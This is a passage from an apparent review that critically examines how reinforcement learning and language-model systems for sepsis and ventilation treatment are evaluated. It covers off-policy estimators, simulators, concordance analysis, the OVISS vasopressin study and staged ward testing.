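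The value of a treatment now is any immediate reward $r_t$ plus the discounted value of the next state if the new policy chooses all later treatments. Once the predicted values settle, the developer averages them over the patients' starting states, using the treatments the new policy would choose.

Every record contributes to the estimate, so it looks much more precise. But the model has to be accurate for treatments that doctors rarely gave, where it is extrapolating. The method also assumes that the records include every factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes this assumption as likely to be false for sepsis records, and replaces the single estimate with bounds that allow for a chosen amount of confounding. These bounds show how easily a hidden factor could overturn the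 result.

A policy that picks doses at random is a good test of the method. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) scored such a policy on a scale where survival counts as +1 and death as −1, before discounting. Fitted Q-evaluation gave it +0.395 (95% interval 0.379 to 0.411), compared with +0.567 for doctors. Taken at face value, that score means about 70% of patients would survive random dosing. The interval is narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from training the model.

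Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's predictions and then corrects them using the weighted errors the model made on real patients. With one decision per patient, the formula is:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat V(s_i)+\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[R_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This example uses the same five patients and treats each stay as a single decision to simplify the arithmetic. The model predicts that 75% of patients would survive under the new rule. It gave patient 4, who died, a 60% chance of survival, and patient 5, who survived, a 90% chance. The errors are −60 and +10 percentage points, and their weighted average is (2 × −60 + 8 × 10)/10 = −4. Adding this to the model's 75% gives a corrected estimate of 71%.

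The doubly robust method is so named because, with enough data, its estimate is correct if either the predictions or the doctors' probabilities are correct. In sepsis both may be wrong, and the correction still depends on very few patients. Pei's team got a doubly robust score of −1.498 for random dosing, although the true value cannot be below −1. In Gottesman's tests, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors' under the doubly robust method but not under a purely weighted one. The group attributed the apparent advantage to overly optimistic predictions from the outcome model.

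Since the methods fail differently, researchers often check whether the estimates agree. The stroke study required the doubly robust and fitted Q estimates to be within 0.02 of each other. They were 0.055 apart with the ordinary reward and 0.007 apart after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because the doubly robust estimate usually starts from the same fitted predictions as the fitted Q estimate, and an error in those predictions can affect both.

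The ranking of policies can also depend on what the evaluator assumes about treatments missing from the data. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluid, never giving it, and giving it by SOFA score, in 500 stays from the Boston database. A standard method could not separate the three. A method that allows for missing treatments clearly favoured always giving fluid. On a scale where lower is better, that policy scored 62.1, the SOFA rule 65.9 and no fluid 68.6. The AI Clinician, which learned from the same database, recommended less fluid than doctors gave.

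*Position* (2024), a critique of the field, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data and found that random policies sometimes beat trained ones, depending on the evaluation method and the reward. A hospital can ask the developer to score random dosing and no treatment by the same method as the product. If either scores about as well as the doctors, the method cannot distinguish good advice from bad.

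### Simulated patients

Another option is to test the policy on simulated patients. The policy chooses a treatment, the simulator generates the patient's next state, and this continues until the patient recovers or dies. This avoids the errors that weighting can introduce, and the developer can simulate as many patients as needed. However, the results are only as accurate as the simulated responses to treatment, which most simulators learn from the same hospital records.

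ICU-Sepsis, a public simulator built from the Boston records, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. It uses the records to estimate a treatment's effect in a given state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. That covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations, or about one in eight. For the rest, the default assumption is that the treatment works like the average of the common ones in that state. Under a harsher optional setting, any rare treatment kills the patient.

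Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, calculated how much this choice matters. Under random dosing, 78% of simulated patients survive with the default setting and about 1% with the harsh one. Under the doctors' own policy, survival drops from 78% to 42% with the harsh setting, because doctors give at least one rare treatment in nearly half of the stays.

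They propose reporting a range for each policy. The harsh setting gives a safe lower limit, because no outcome is worse than death. The default gives an upper limit only if rare treatments are no better than the common ones, which they call the "no hidden benefit" assumption. One policy certainly beats another if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. They tested this on a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew, and none of 152,237 such conclusions was wrong. When they had to estimate the effects of the common treatments from data, as a real benchmark must, about one in ten was wrong.

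On ICU-Sepsis itself, 46.3% of the comparisons in which at least one policy sometimes used rare treatments could be settled by assuming that those treatments had no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, only 6.6% could be settled. Allowing just a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit cut the 46.3% to 24.9%. This is a problem for assessing unconventional advice, because the assumption rules out in advance that an unusual treatment might be better than the usual ones. Without it, none of the 19 policies examined in detail could be shown to beat even random dosing.

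Newer simulators generate a whole patient record. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a "digital twin" on the records of 36,930 intensive care patients from eight hospitals. It is built like a small language model, but it predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a laboratory result or a drug dose. To test a treatment, the researchers insert it into the record and let the model predict what follows. Their planner simulates several courses of treatment and recommends the first step of the best one.

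They also checked how the twin responds to larger doses by inserting the same drug repeatedly into the records of severely ill patients. With steroids, predicted mortality was 38% after one insertion, 37% after ten and 12% after twenty. More than 60 randomised trials have tested steroids in sepsis and doctors still disagree about who should get them, so an effect that large is not believable. Patients have to live for some time to receive that many doses, so the model may have learned to associate the doses with survival. With vasopressors, predicted mortality rose from 49% to 73% at ten insertions and fell back to 52% at twenty. Confounding by severity would produce such a rise.

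In simulation, the planner did better than a more conventional reinforcement learning system. Pickard's team worried that the planner might be exploiting quirks of the twin, the simulator it plans with, so they let it plan with an early version of the twin and scored it on a later one. The advantage remained. Contrary to the team's conclusion, this rules out only part of the concern, because both versions learned from the same records and so probably share the same confounding.

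The team also scored both systems by importance sampling, and they came out about equal and above the doctors. When set to minimise deaths, the planner recommended more steroids than doctors gave, while the conventional system recommended fewer. They can hardly both be right about steroids, and the scores did not show which was wrong.

### Comparing patients who did and did not get the recommended dose

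Concordance analysis compares the outcomes of patients whose care matched the system's advice with the outcomes of those whose care did not. It is the easiest method to understand, but probably also the easiest to misread. The AI Clinician's original publication plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the system recommended. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero and rose in both directions. This pattern can be misread as strong evidence that patients do best when doctors follow the advice.

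Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two others who built the AI Clinician, had warned about such plots in a paper a few months earlier. The plot for their own learned policy had the same U shape, but so did the plots for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment curve has its shape because the difference from a recommended dose of zero is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. The other curves look similar because most doses are small. The researchers had divided the doses into four equally common levels, and all but the highest are close to zero on the scale of the plot. A policy's curve is therefore nearly the same as the no-treatment curve unless the policy recommends the highest level.

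Concordance can mislead even without this problem of scale. Suppose 600 stable patients need no vasopressor, the system's advice matches the doctors' decision for all of them, and 5% die. Another 400 patients are unstable, the advice matches the doctors' decision for half of them, and 30% die whatever dose they get. Among the 800 patients whose care matched the advice, 90 die (about 11%). Among the other 200, 60 die (30%). Following the advice made no difference to survival, but the death rate is much lower in the matched group because that group includes all the stable patients.

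The method therefore assumes that matched and unmatched patients started with the same risk, or that the analyst can adjust for the difference. Adjusting for severity would remove the error in this example because the data include stability, but it can't remove the error when the doctor departed from the advice because of something nobody recorded. Tan and colleagues used a regression version of this method for their notes-based reward, so the same doubt applies to their results.

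### Keeping the advice close to practice

One response to these problems is to build systems that stay close to what doctors already do. Systems need this limit during training as well as evaluation, because a rare treatment may get the highest score by chance, and a system that learns only from old records cannot try the treatment and correct the estimate.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) describes the main remedies. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of treatments that are unfamiliar in a given state. Implicit Q-learning trains only on treatments that appear in the records, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of any others. Wanjari adds a penalty that reduces the reward more the further a patient and treatment are from the ten most similar cases in the records. The most familiar 30% of cases incur no penalty.

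On sepsis records, plain implicit Q-learning matched doctors' choices 69% of the time and scored its own choices slightly below theirs. Wanjari calls this a collapse into copying. The version with the penalty matched doctors' choices 64% of the time and scored its own slightly above theirs. But each system produced the scores for its own choices, so they are not evidence that patients would do better.

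Such methods can bring a policy's advice very close to what doctors already do. In *Black Box to Bedside*, a penalty for departing from the doctors' choices raised the policy's agreement with them from 23% to 91% without lowering its estimated value. This may be reassuring, or it may mean that the estimate could not detect the value of the advice that the penalty removed.

A penalty for rarity lowers the scores of good treatments that few doctors have tried, as well as bad ones. In the earlier invented example, the usual low dose was worth 40 points, and the higher dose, which only a fifth of patients received, was worth 56. A 20-point penalty for unfamiliar treatments would reduce the higher dose to 36, and the system would recommend the low dose. If the eight-point difference in survival was real, the penalty would have hidden the kind of improvement the system was built to find. *Optimizing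 Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) notes that advice must be similar enough to current practice to seem safe, yet different enough to improve care. Staying close to current practice also means copying it when it harms the patient, as with the comfort-care pattern that Ren and Liao examined.

It also doesn't guarantee a reliable evaluation. Conservative Q-learning produced the stroke policy with an effective sample size of 0.21%. Pei's team trained a model only to imitate doctors, and its effective sample size was 2.46 patients out of 500, because small differences between the model's choices and doctors' estimated habits multiply over a stay. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (2026) compared an imitation policy with two conservative ones. All three recommended more vasopressor at lower blood pressures, which is sensible,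 but their estimated values varied a lot and the error ranges overlapped.

Gottesman and colleagues advise developers to stay close to current medical practice because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". They expect such systems to help doctors "mimic the best doctors at their best moments" and to suggest small changes worth exploring. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) presented their recommendations to medical readers in *Nature Medicine*. Their position seems right for any system supported only by past records, and it means that advice that departs further from practice needs a trial.

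### Language models that give no probabilities

Calculating importance weights requires the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment in the record. A language model that answers in free text does not give this probability. It might write "start low-dose norepinephrine", "consider early vasopressor support", or a paragraph that mentions both fluids and caution. A single answer does not show how likely the model was to recommend norepinephrine at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Repeated sampling would give a rough estimate, but a treatment the model rarely recommends might never appear in the samples.

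Pei and colleagues solve this in their system, R-LLMC, by restricting the model's output to two digits from 0 to 4, the first for the vasopressor level and the second for the fluid level. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, so the researchers keep only the five valid digits and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. They do the same for the fluid level, given each vasopressor level. If the model gives vasopressor level 2 a probability of 0.3, and then fluid level 1 a probability of 0.4, the combination has a probability of 0.12. Doing this for all 25 combinations gives a complete policy that standard methods can evaluate. However, the model can no longer recommend anything else, such as looking for an abscess.

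The team first trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate doctors' choices. For each decision it proposes eight treatments at random according to its probabilities, with repeats allowed. A separate numerical model, trained on survival, picks the one with the highest estimated value, after setting aside candidates on which its two internal estimates disagree too much (unless that would leave none). The final probability of each treatment still has an exact formula:

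$$\pi(a)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8$$

$F(a)$ is the total probability of all treatments ranked no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ is the total for those ranked strictly lower. Suppose the numerical model ranks a treatment first and the language model gives it a 10% probability. With eight proposals, the system will choose it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the language model gives it 1%, that falls to about 8%, and a treatment the language model never proposes cannot be chosen. The number of proposals therefore controls how far the system can move from practice.

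A separate language model writes the explanation after the treatment is fixed. This prevents a persuasive argument from influencing the dose, but it also means the explanation is not the reason for the choice.

On 500 Boston patients held back for testing, R-LLMC had a doubly robust score of 0.881 against 0.667 for doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). R-LLMC also scored higher on fitted Q-evaluation, at 0.685 against 0.567. Without training on doctors' choices, the same language model scored below the doctors on both measures. A simple numerical model put through the same selection step did about as well as the language model, so the estimated gain came from that step and had little to do with language.

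The diagnostics are much less encouraging. R-LLMC's effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500, and one patient carried about two-thirds of the total weight. The team limited each step's probability ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit a limit. Without the rule about disagreement, the doubly robust score was 1.022, above the highest possible value of 1. Taken literally, even the reported score of 0.881 means that at most 6% of patients would die, compared with the 15.2% who did. Pei's team say that exact probabilities make evaluation possible but not precise, and that their scores do not measure changes in mortality.

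They also tried the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where 34% died. They kept the trained language model, refitted the numerical parts to local data, and evaluated only the vasopressor dose. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they blended each policy with the local doctors' usual practice. R-LLMC's advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the Beijing records do not show whether its advice was better or worse than the doctors' own decisions.

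## Reading a positive retrospective study: early vasopressin in septic shock

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strongest retrospective studies in favour of unconventional advice for sepsis. The team trained a reinforcement learning system to advise when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, and it recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors gave it to. Patients whose care matched the advice were less likely to die. The study appeared in *JAMA* and used data from 232 hospitals. The team reported both favourable and unfavourable checks, so a reviewer can judge how far to rely on the result.

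### One decision an hour

Kalimouttou's team trained the system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine for septic shock. They held out another 628 patients from the same hospitals for internal validation, then tested the finished rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Of these patients, 6,251 came from a Pennsylvania health system, 3,056 from one Boston hospital and 910 from a database that covers 208 hospitals.

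The team divided up to 120 hours after the onset of shock into one-hour steps. The system's only decision at each step was whether to start vasopressin. The short steps and the lack of crude dose levels avoid some of the AI Clinician's problems. The system received 14 measurements that changed from hour to hour, such as blood pressure, lactate and the norepinephrine dose. It did not receive the source of the infection, the microbe responsible or the time when clinicians treated the source.

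*OVISS*, a critique on the intensive care review website The Bottom Line, lists the system's rewards. The system lost 20 points if a patient died and earned 1 for each hour of survival. It also earned 1 point when lactate fell, 1 when the norepinephrine dose fell, 1 when a low blood pressure recovered to 65 mmHg, and 3 when the SOFA score fell. Counting only the points for survival and death, a patient who leaves intensive care in good condition after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44.

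These weights also favour vasopressin whether or not it helps patients live longer. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so a system that earns points for a lower norepinephrine dose will tend to recommend it. The SOFA score also counts vasopressor doses, so the same drop in norepinephrine may earn points twice. This bias affects the rule itself but not the team's comparison of deaths, which does not use the reward.

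### How far the rule departs from practice

These are the figures for the 10,217 external patients.

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

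The rule differs from the doctors' practice much more in how many patients get vasopressin than in when they get it. It would give the drug to more than half of the patients who never received it. Reports of the study tend to stress timing, but the typical start moved by only an hour, and in the Boston data the rule's start was an hour later than the doctors'.

The rule's median norepinephrine dose for starting vasopressin, 0.20, looks early in some hospitals and late in others. Doctors in the Pennsylvania system started at about 0.6, so 0.20 would be a large change for them. Doctors in the California hospitals started at about 0.14. The rule's starts also varied widely. A quarter came at 0.08 or less, while only a quarter of the doctors' starts came below 0.17.

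### What the odds ratio compares

The main result is an adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) when care matched the rule. The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and a ratio below 1 favours the rule. About 41% of the external patients died. If the ratio applied to a whole stay and following the rule caused the difference, mortality would fall to about 36%, which is about one life saved for every 20 patients. That would be a very large benefit from using a cheap, familiar drug differently.

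The odds ratio comes from a form of concordance analysis in which each hour is scored separately. An hour counts as a match if the doctor followed the rule, whether by starting vasopressin or by holding off. Many of the matching hours therefore involve no vasopressin, and the odds ratio does not compare patients who got vasopressin on the rule's schedule with patients who did not.

Few patients received the treatment as the rule would have given it. The rule advised vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors also started it at some point, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the same hour as the rule. An hour's difference may hardly matter clinically, but if so, it is unclear what the system's hourly decisions add.

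The team also analyzed patients whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours, and found that matching the rule made no clear difference to them. Doctors' median start was at five hours, so this group includes more than half of the patients who received the drug. The result is less certain because the group is smaller, but one would still hope to see the benefit of good timing among patients treated early.

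The regression also weights patients, and because the rule and the doctors often disagreed, a few patients can dominate the result here too. The team capped the weights, which adds some bias, and The Bottom Line asks how many patients reached the cap. A hospital should ask for that number and the effective sample size.

Patients whose care matched the rule's advice had much lower odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49) and similar odds of ventilator use (1.00, 0.96 to 1.04). Vasopressin may well help the kidneys, but halving the odds seems too large an effect for a change in timing. Patients with healthier kidneys may have been easier to treat as the rule advised.

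The ventilator result has a different problem. Kalimouttou's team reports that 1% of the Boston patients were on a ventilator when shock began, but *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used the same database, puts the figure at 88% or more in every treatment group. Differences in how the two teams selected patients can hardly explain such a gap. Either they defined ventilation very differently or one of them extracted the data wrongly. The discrepancy matters because ventilation in OVISS is both an input to the rule and an outcome.

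The usual definition of septic shock requires a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, yet the median level at onset was 1.8 or 1.9 in the California, Boston and 208-hospital data. Some patients may have met the definition at a slightly different time. A trial that applied the definition strictly might enrol sicker patients than those whose data were used to develop the rule.

### Small changes to the analysis

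The team estimated the rule's total reward by weighted importance sampling. Across the validation data, the rule scored 31 points more than the doctors (interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 internal validation patients, who came from the hospitals where the system was trained, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). That interval is too wide to show whether the rule was better or worse than the doctors. This is unsurprising with so few patients, but it means that the evidence for the rule comes entirely from the other hospitals.

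The team also repeated the work with different settings.

| Change | Association between matching the rule and death |
|---|---|
| None (main analysis) | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pennsylvania data | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
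| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

The paper calls the Pennsylvania result consistent with the main one. The estimate is in the same direction, but its interval includes 1, and these patients make up 61% of the external data. Differences between hospitals are a plausible source of bias here, because units that start vasopressin promptly may also be quicker with other care.

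The last three rows show that the same method, applied to the same patients with settings that seem equally reasonable, can produce a rule with no clear link to survival. They do not show that the published rule fails, because changing the reward, the discount factor or the time step produces a new rule. The Bottom Line considers the reward values arbitrary. Unless a developer can explain why a falling SOFA score counts three times as much as a falling lactate, it is hard to justify the rule built on those values.

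### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Kalimouttou's team adjusted for the severity of illness as far as the records allowed, but a factor that nobody recorded could still explain the result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 to assess this possibility. It is the minimum strength of association that such a factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything already adjusted for, to explain away the whole result.

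Suppose a hidden factor is $a$ times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of death by $b$. The most it can distort the risk ratio between the groups is

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

To find the E-value, set $a$ and $b$ to the same number $E$ and ask when the distortion equals the observed risk ratio $RR$:

$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1}=RR \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

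The formula needs a ratio above 1, so the first step is to invert 0.81, which gives 1.23. This is still an odds ratio, and when death is common an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. The usual approximation is to take the square root, which gives 1.11. Then

$$E=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times 0.11}\approx 1.46$$

This is the figure in the paper. Without the square root, the result would have been 1.77, which is too high when two in five patients die.

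For the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, the same steps invert 0.91 to get 1.10, take the square root to get 1.05, and give an E-value of about 1.27. So a hidden factor with risk ratios of 1.46 for both treatment and death could account for the entire association, and one with risk ratios of 1.27 could extend the interval to include no effect.

The paper describes a confounder that increases both adherence to the rule and mortality, but such a factor would hide a benefit. To create a false benefit, a confounder must increase one and decrease the other.

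An undrained infection could confound the comparison. In this invented example, the source of infection remains uncontrolled in 40% of the patients whose care matched the rule and in 60% of the others. Of patients with an uncontrolled source, 55% die, compared with 30% of those with a controlled source. Vasopressin has no effect on anyone.

| | Matched the rule | Did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Source uncontrolled | 40% of patients, 55% die | 60% of patients, 55% die |
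| Source controlled | 60% of patients, 30% die | 40% of patients, 30% die |
| All patients | 40% die | 45% die |

The odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (45/55), or 0.81. The factor in this example is 1.5 times as common in one group and multiplies the risk of death by 1.8, and both figures are somewhat higher than the E-value. That is normal, because the E-value describes the worst case. Nobody knows whether the real difference in source control was close to this large, because the OVISS data do not include source control.

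Results from Zhang's team give some idea of how much confounding affects comparisons of these treatments. The team used the Boston records to imitate a trial, comparing patients who had vasopressin added in the first three hours of shock with patients who stayed on norepinephrine alone. Before adjustment, 53.8% of the vasopressin group died in hospital, against 38.1% of the others. After adjustment for 24 characteristics, vasopressin was estimated to increase deaths within 14 days by 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 7.8 to an increase of 5.5. Most of the apparent harm disappeared after adjustment because doctors had given vasopressin to much sicker patients.

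This result does not refute OVISS, because the interval includes a reduction in deaths as large as OVISS implies, and the researchers tested early vasopressin in general, not the rule. They reported an E-value of 1.24 for the vasopressin comparison and called it the comparison most exposed to confounding. They also cite another study that emulated a trial and found a benefit when doctors started vasopressin within six hours. Retrospective studies of the same question, two of them using the same databases, have produced different results.

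### Tests that should find nothing

Kalimouttou's team also ran two falsification tests, which check for associations that should not exist. If one appears, something other than the treatment must be producing it.

In the first, the outcome was whether death fell in an odd or even-numbered hour. Following the rule cannot plausibly affect this, and the odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) showed no clear association. But an undrained abscess cannot affect it either, because it makes death more likely in odd and even hours alike. The test might catch a programming error or a badly fitted model, but it would miss the confounding that matters most here. A better choice would be something more common in sicker patients that vasopressin cannot change, such as a blood transfusion the day before the shock began.

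The second test replaced the rule with a fixed one, to start vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. The odds ratio for following this rule was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). The researchers considered the lack of association reassuring, and in one respect it is. If the OVISS result merely reflected care by attentive teams that start everything early, the two-hour rule would probably have looked good too.

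Giving everyone vasopressin at two hours is an odd choice for a rule that should have no effect, though. If early vasopressin saves lives, this rule ought to help, since the OVISS rule gives the drug to 87% of patients at a median of four hours. The result therefore counts against the simplest reading of the study, that earlier is better. Any benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour for each patient, and only 338 patients are known to have started vasopressin in that hour.

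The team also compared the system with three simple rules for starting vasopressin: when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, or when blood pressure is still low 12 hours after onset. All three were associated with more deaths than usual care. But each applies only once the patient is very ill, so confounding by severity could easily make them look harmful. The published comparisons do not include the obvious alternative, a fixed early threshold such as starting whenever norepinephrine reaches 0.20. If that rule did as well as the system, a hospital would not need the software.

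### What randomised trials and guidelines say about early vasopressin

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to the drug by chance, so an undrained abscess is about equally likely in both groups. VASST, published in 2008, assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine alone or with low-dose vasopressin, and deaths at 28 days did not differ significantly overall. Patients with milder shock, who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, seemed to do better with vasopressin. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* gives their mortality as 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it at 28 days (p = 0.05), and 35.8% and 46.1% at 90 days (p = 0.04).

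For a 70-kilogram adult, 15 micrograms a minute is about 0.21 micrograms per kilogram per minute, almost exactly the rule's median. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup to support their rule. It is their best outside evidence, but it is weak. A test of whether vasopressin worked differently in milder and more severe shock gave p = 0.10, so chance could explain the pattern.

VANISH, published in 2016, came closer to testing early use. Its patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16, lower than the rule's, and their mortality did not differ significantly from that of patients on norepinephrine, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. There was a hint that fewer patients on vasopressin needed dialysis. The same review describes a pooled analysis of individual patient data from the vasopressin trials,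 which found no overall survival benefit. Survival appeared better at 28 days among patients on lower vasopressor doses, but the difference did not last.

The rule treats 87% of patients, so a trial of early vasopressin for nearly everyone is a reasonable guide to what it would achieve. Its defenders can fairly object that these trials gave vasopressin according to a protocol, whereas the system picks the moment for each patient, but a rule that treats so many patients is not very selective. VANISH makes it look unlikely that earlier treatment alone would lower mortality by five points, though it compared vasopressin with norepinephrine and did not test the rule.

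Guidelines have meanwhile moved towards the rule. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest adding vasopressin for patients "on escalating doses of norepinephrine", with moderate certainty and no dose threshold. Of the people who wrote the guidelines, 85.1% said they add vasopressin in this situation, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3, according to a passage quoted in ICU Management & Practice (2026).

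Adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is 0.20 and rising is therefore only mildly unconventional today. Adding it when the dose is steady at 0.08 is more unconventional, because the guideline does not cover such patients and the trials offer little support. The rule recommends both, and a hospital could reasonably be much more open to the first recommendation than to the second.

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reported that the researchers planned to introduce the model in live care and then expand nationally, but no randomised trial of the rule seems to have begun. The closest trial is CASPER-Pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, which expects to enrol 300 patients, according to Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*. It uses alerts in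 the electronic record to assign patients to early or usual vasopressin timing, based on their norepinephrine dose. MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients* lists the trial as recruiting and says its main aim is to find out whether the alerts can produce two groups with different timing. A larger trial of this kind would still test a dose threshold rather than the OVISS system.

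The Bottom Line criticises the study but favours a real-world evaluation with a human checking each decision. Jason Lesnick, who reviewed the study for clinicians, called it "interesting but not practice-changing". Both judgements seem right. OVISS is a good reason to test earlier vasopressin in a trial, but it does not justify giving the drug to 87% of patients with septic shock.

### VentPilot reports its benefit in days

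The same questions apply to VentPilot, a reinforcement learning system that recommends ventilator settings. Lee and colleagues published their study of it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. The study included 4,296 adults. The researchers used data from 3,002 patients at a Seoul hospital to develop the system, then validated it on 283 others from that hospital and 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. The critical care researcher Azra Bihorac discusses the study in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

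Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days usually means the days in the first 28 on which a patient is alive and breathing without the machine, with death counted as zero. A difference of five days could therefore come from better survival or faster recovery.

This evidence also rests on concordance between doctors and software. Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, notes that agreement may be more common in patients whose course was easier to manage. This concern is more serious for ventilation than for vasopressin, because a patient who is recovering well needs gentle, predictable settings on which doctors and software will readily agree, and will soon come off the ventilator. The benefit was also larger in the smaller group, which came from the hospital where the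 system was developed, than in the other group, which was a harder test of the system.

Fitted Q-evaluation also scored VentPilot higher than the doctors, but that score is in units of the system's own reward and doesn't directly measure days. Lee's team acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation.

A randomised trial of another automated ventilation system gives some reason for caution. The trial, published in *JAMA* in 2025, compared INTELLiVENT-ASV, software that adjusts the ventilator by itself, with conventional ventilation under a protocol. It found no increase in ventilator-free days at day 28 (The Bottom Line, *ACTiVE*). INTELLiVENT-ASV works differently from VentPilot, so VentPilot could still do better, but a gain of three to five days from improved settings alone would be surprising.

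## Testing the system on the ward, from silent running to randomised trials

A hospital cannot determine from past records whether OVISS or VentPilot would help patients, so it has to collect new evidence. It can do this in stages, extending the advice to more patients only when the results of the previous stage justify it. The usual stages are silent mode, simulation, supervised use with a few patients and a randomised trial, followed by monitoring for as long as the hospital uses the system. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, fewer than 10% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved have been tested in a prospective clinical trial.

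### Silent mode

In silent mode, the software runs on live patient data but its advice does not reach the treating team. This can expose faults that do not appear in cleaned research records, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours late or a pump that reports its dose in different units from the ones the software expects. Silent running also shows how often the system would give unconventional advice in that hospital, how extreme the advice would be, and whether it stays within any fixed dose limits.

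The Epic Sepsis Model, which detects sepsis but does not advise on treatment, shows why local checks matter. Many hospitals were already using it when an independent validation found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%), according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. A hospital could have found this out through a silent run before anyone relied on the alerts.

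Silent mode cannot show whether the advice would have helped, because nobody acts on it. Suppose the system recommends vasopressin at noon and the doctors do not give it. By one o'clock the patient's condition reflects the doctors' treatment, so the next recommendation is for a patient the system would have treated differently. The patient never receives the full course of treatment the system would have chosen. Comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with the system against the rest is a form of concordance analysis and has the same limitations.

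Agreement with doctors is nevertheless tempting to measure, because silent running provides the figure immediately. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol of an international study of software that recommends ventilator settings. The study's main result will be the share of time that actual settings match the recommended ones in patients ventilated for more than 24 hours. A high share would mean that the advice is conventional and probably not dangerous, but a low share would not show whether the software is better or worse than the doctors.

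Silent running also raises an ethical problem, because the system may produce information that would have helped a patient. The hospital can appoint someone outside the treating team to read the output and allow them to warn the ward about an obvious oversight, such as a very low blood pressure that nobody has noticed.

The hospital should write down what would stop the run before it starts. One dose above a fixed limit, or one calculated from another patient's data, should halt everything until the developer has found the cause. So should dangerous advice, as judged by independent intensive care doctors, if it is more frequent than an agreed limit. A short run cannot show that such advice is rare. If none of $n$ patients receives a dangerous recommendation, the true rate could still be as high as

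$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. This is 18% for 15 patients and 1% for 300.

### The AI Clinician in silent mode: XP1

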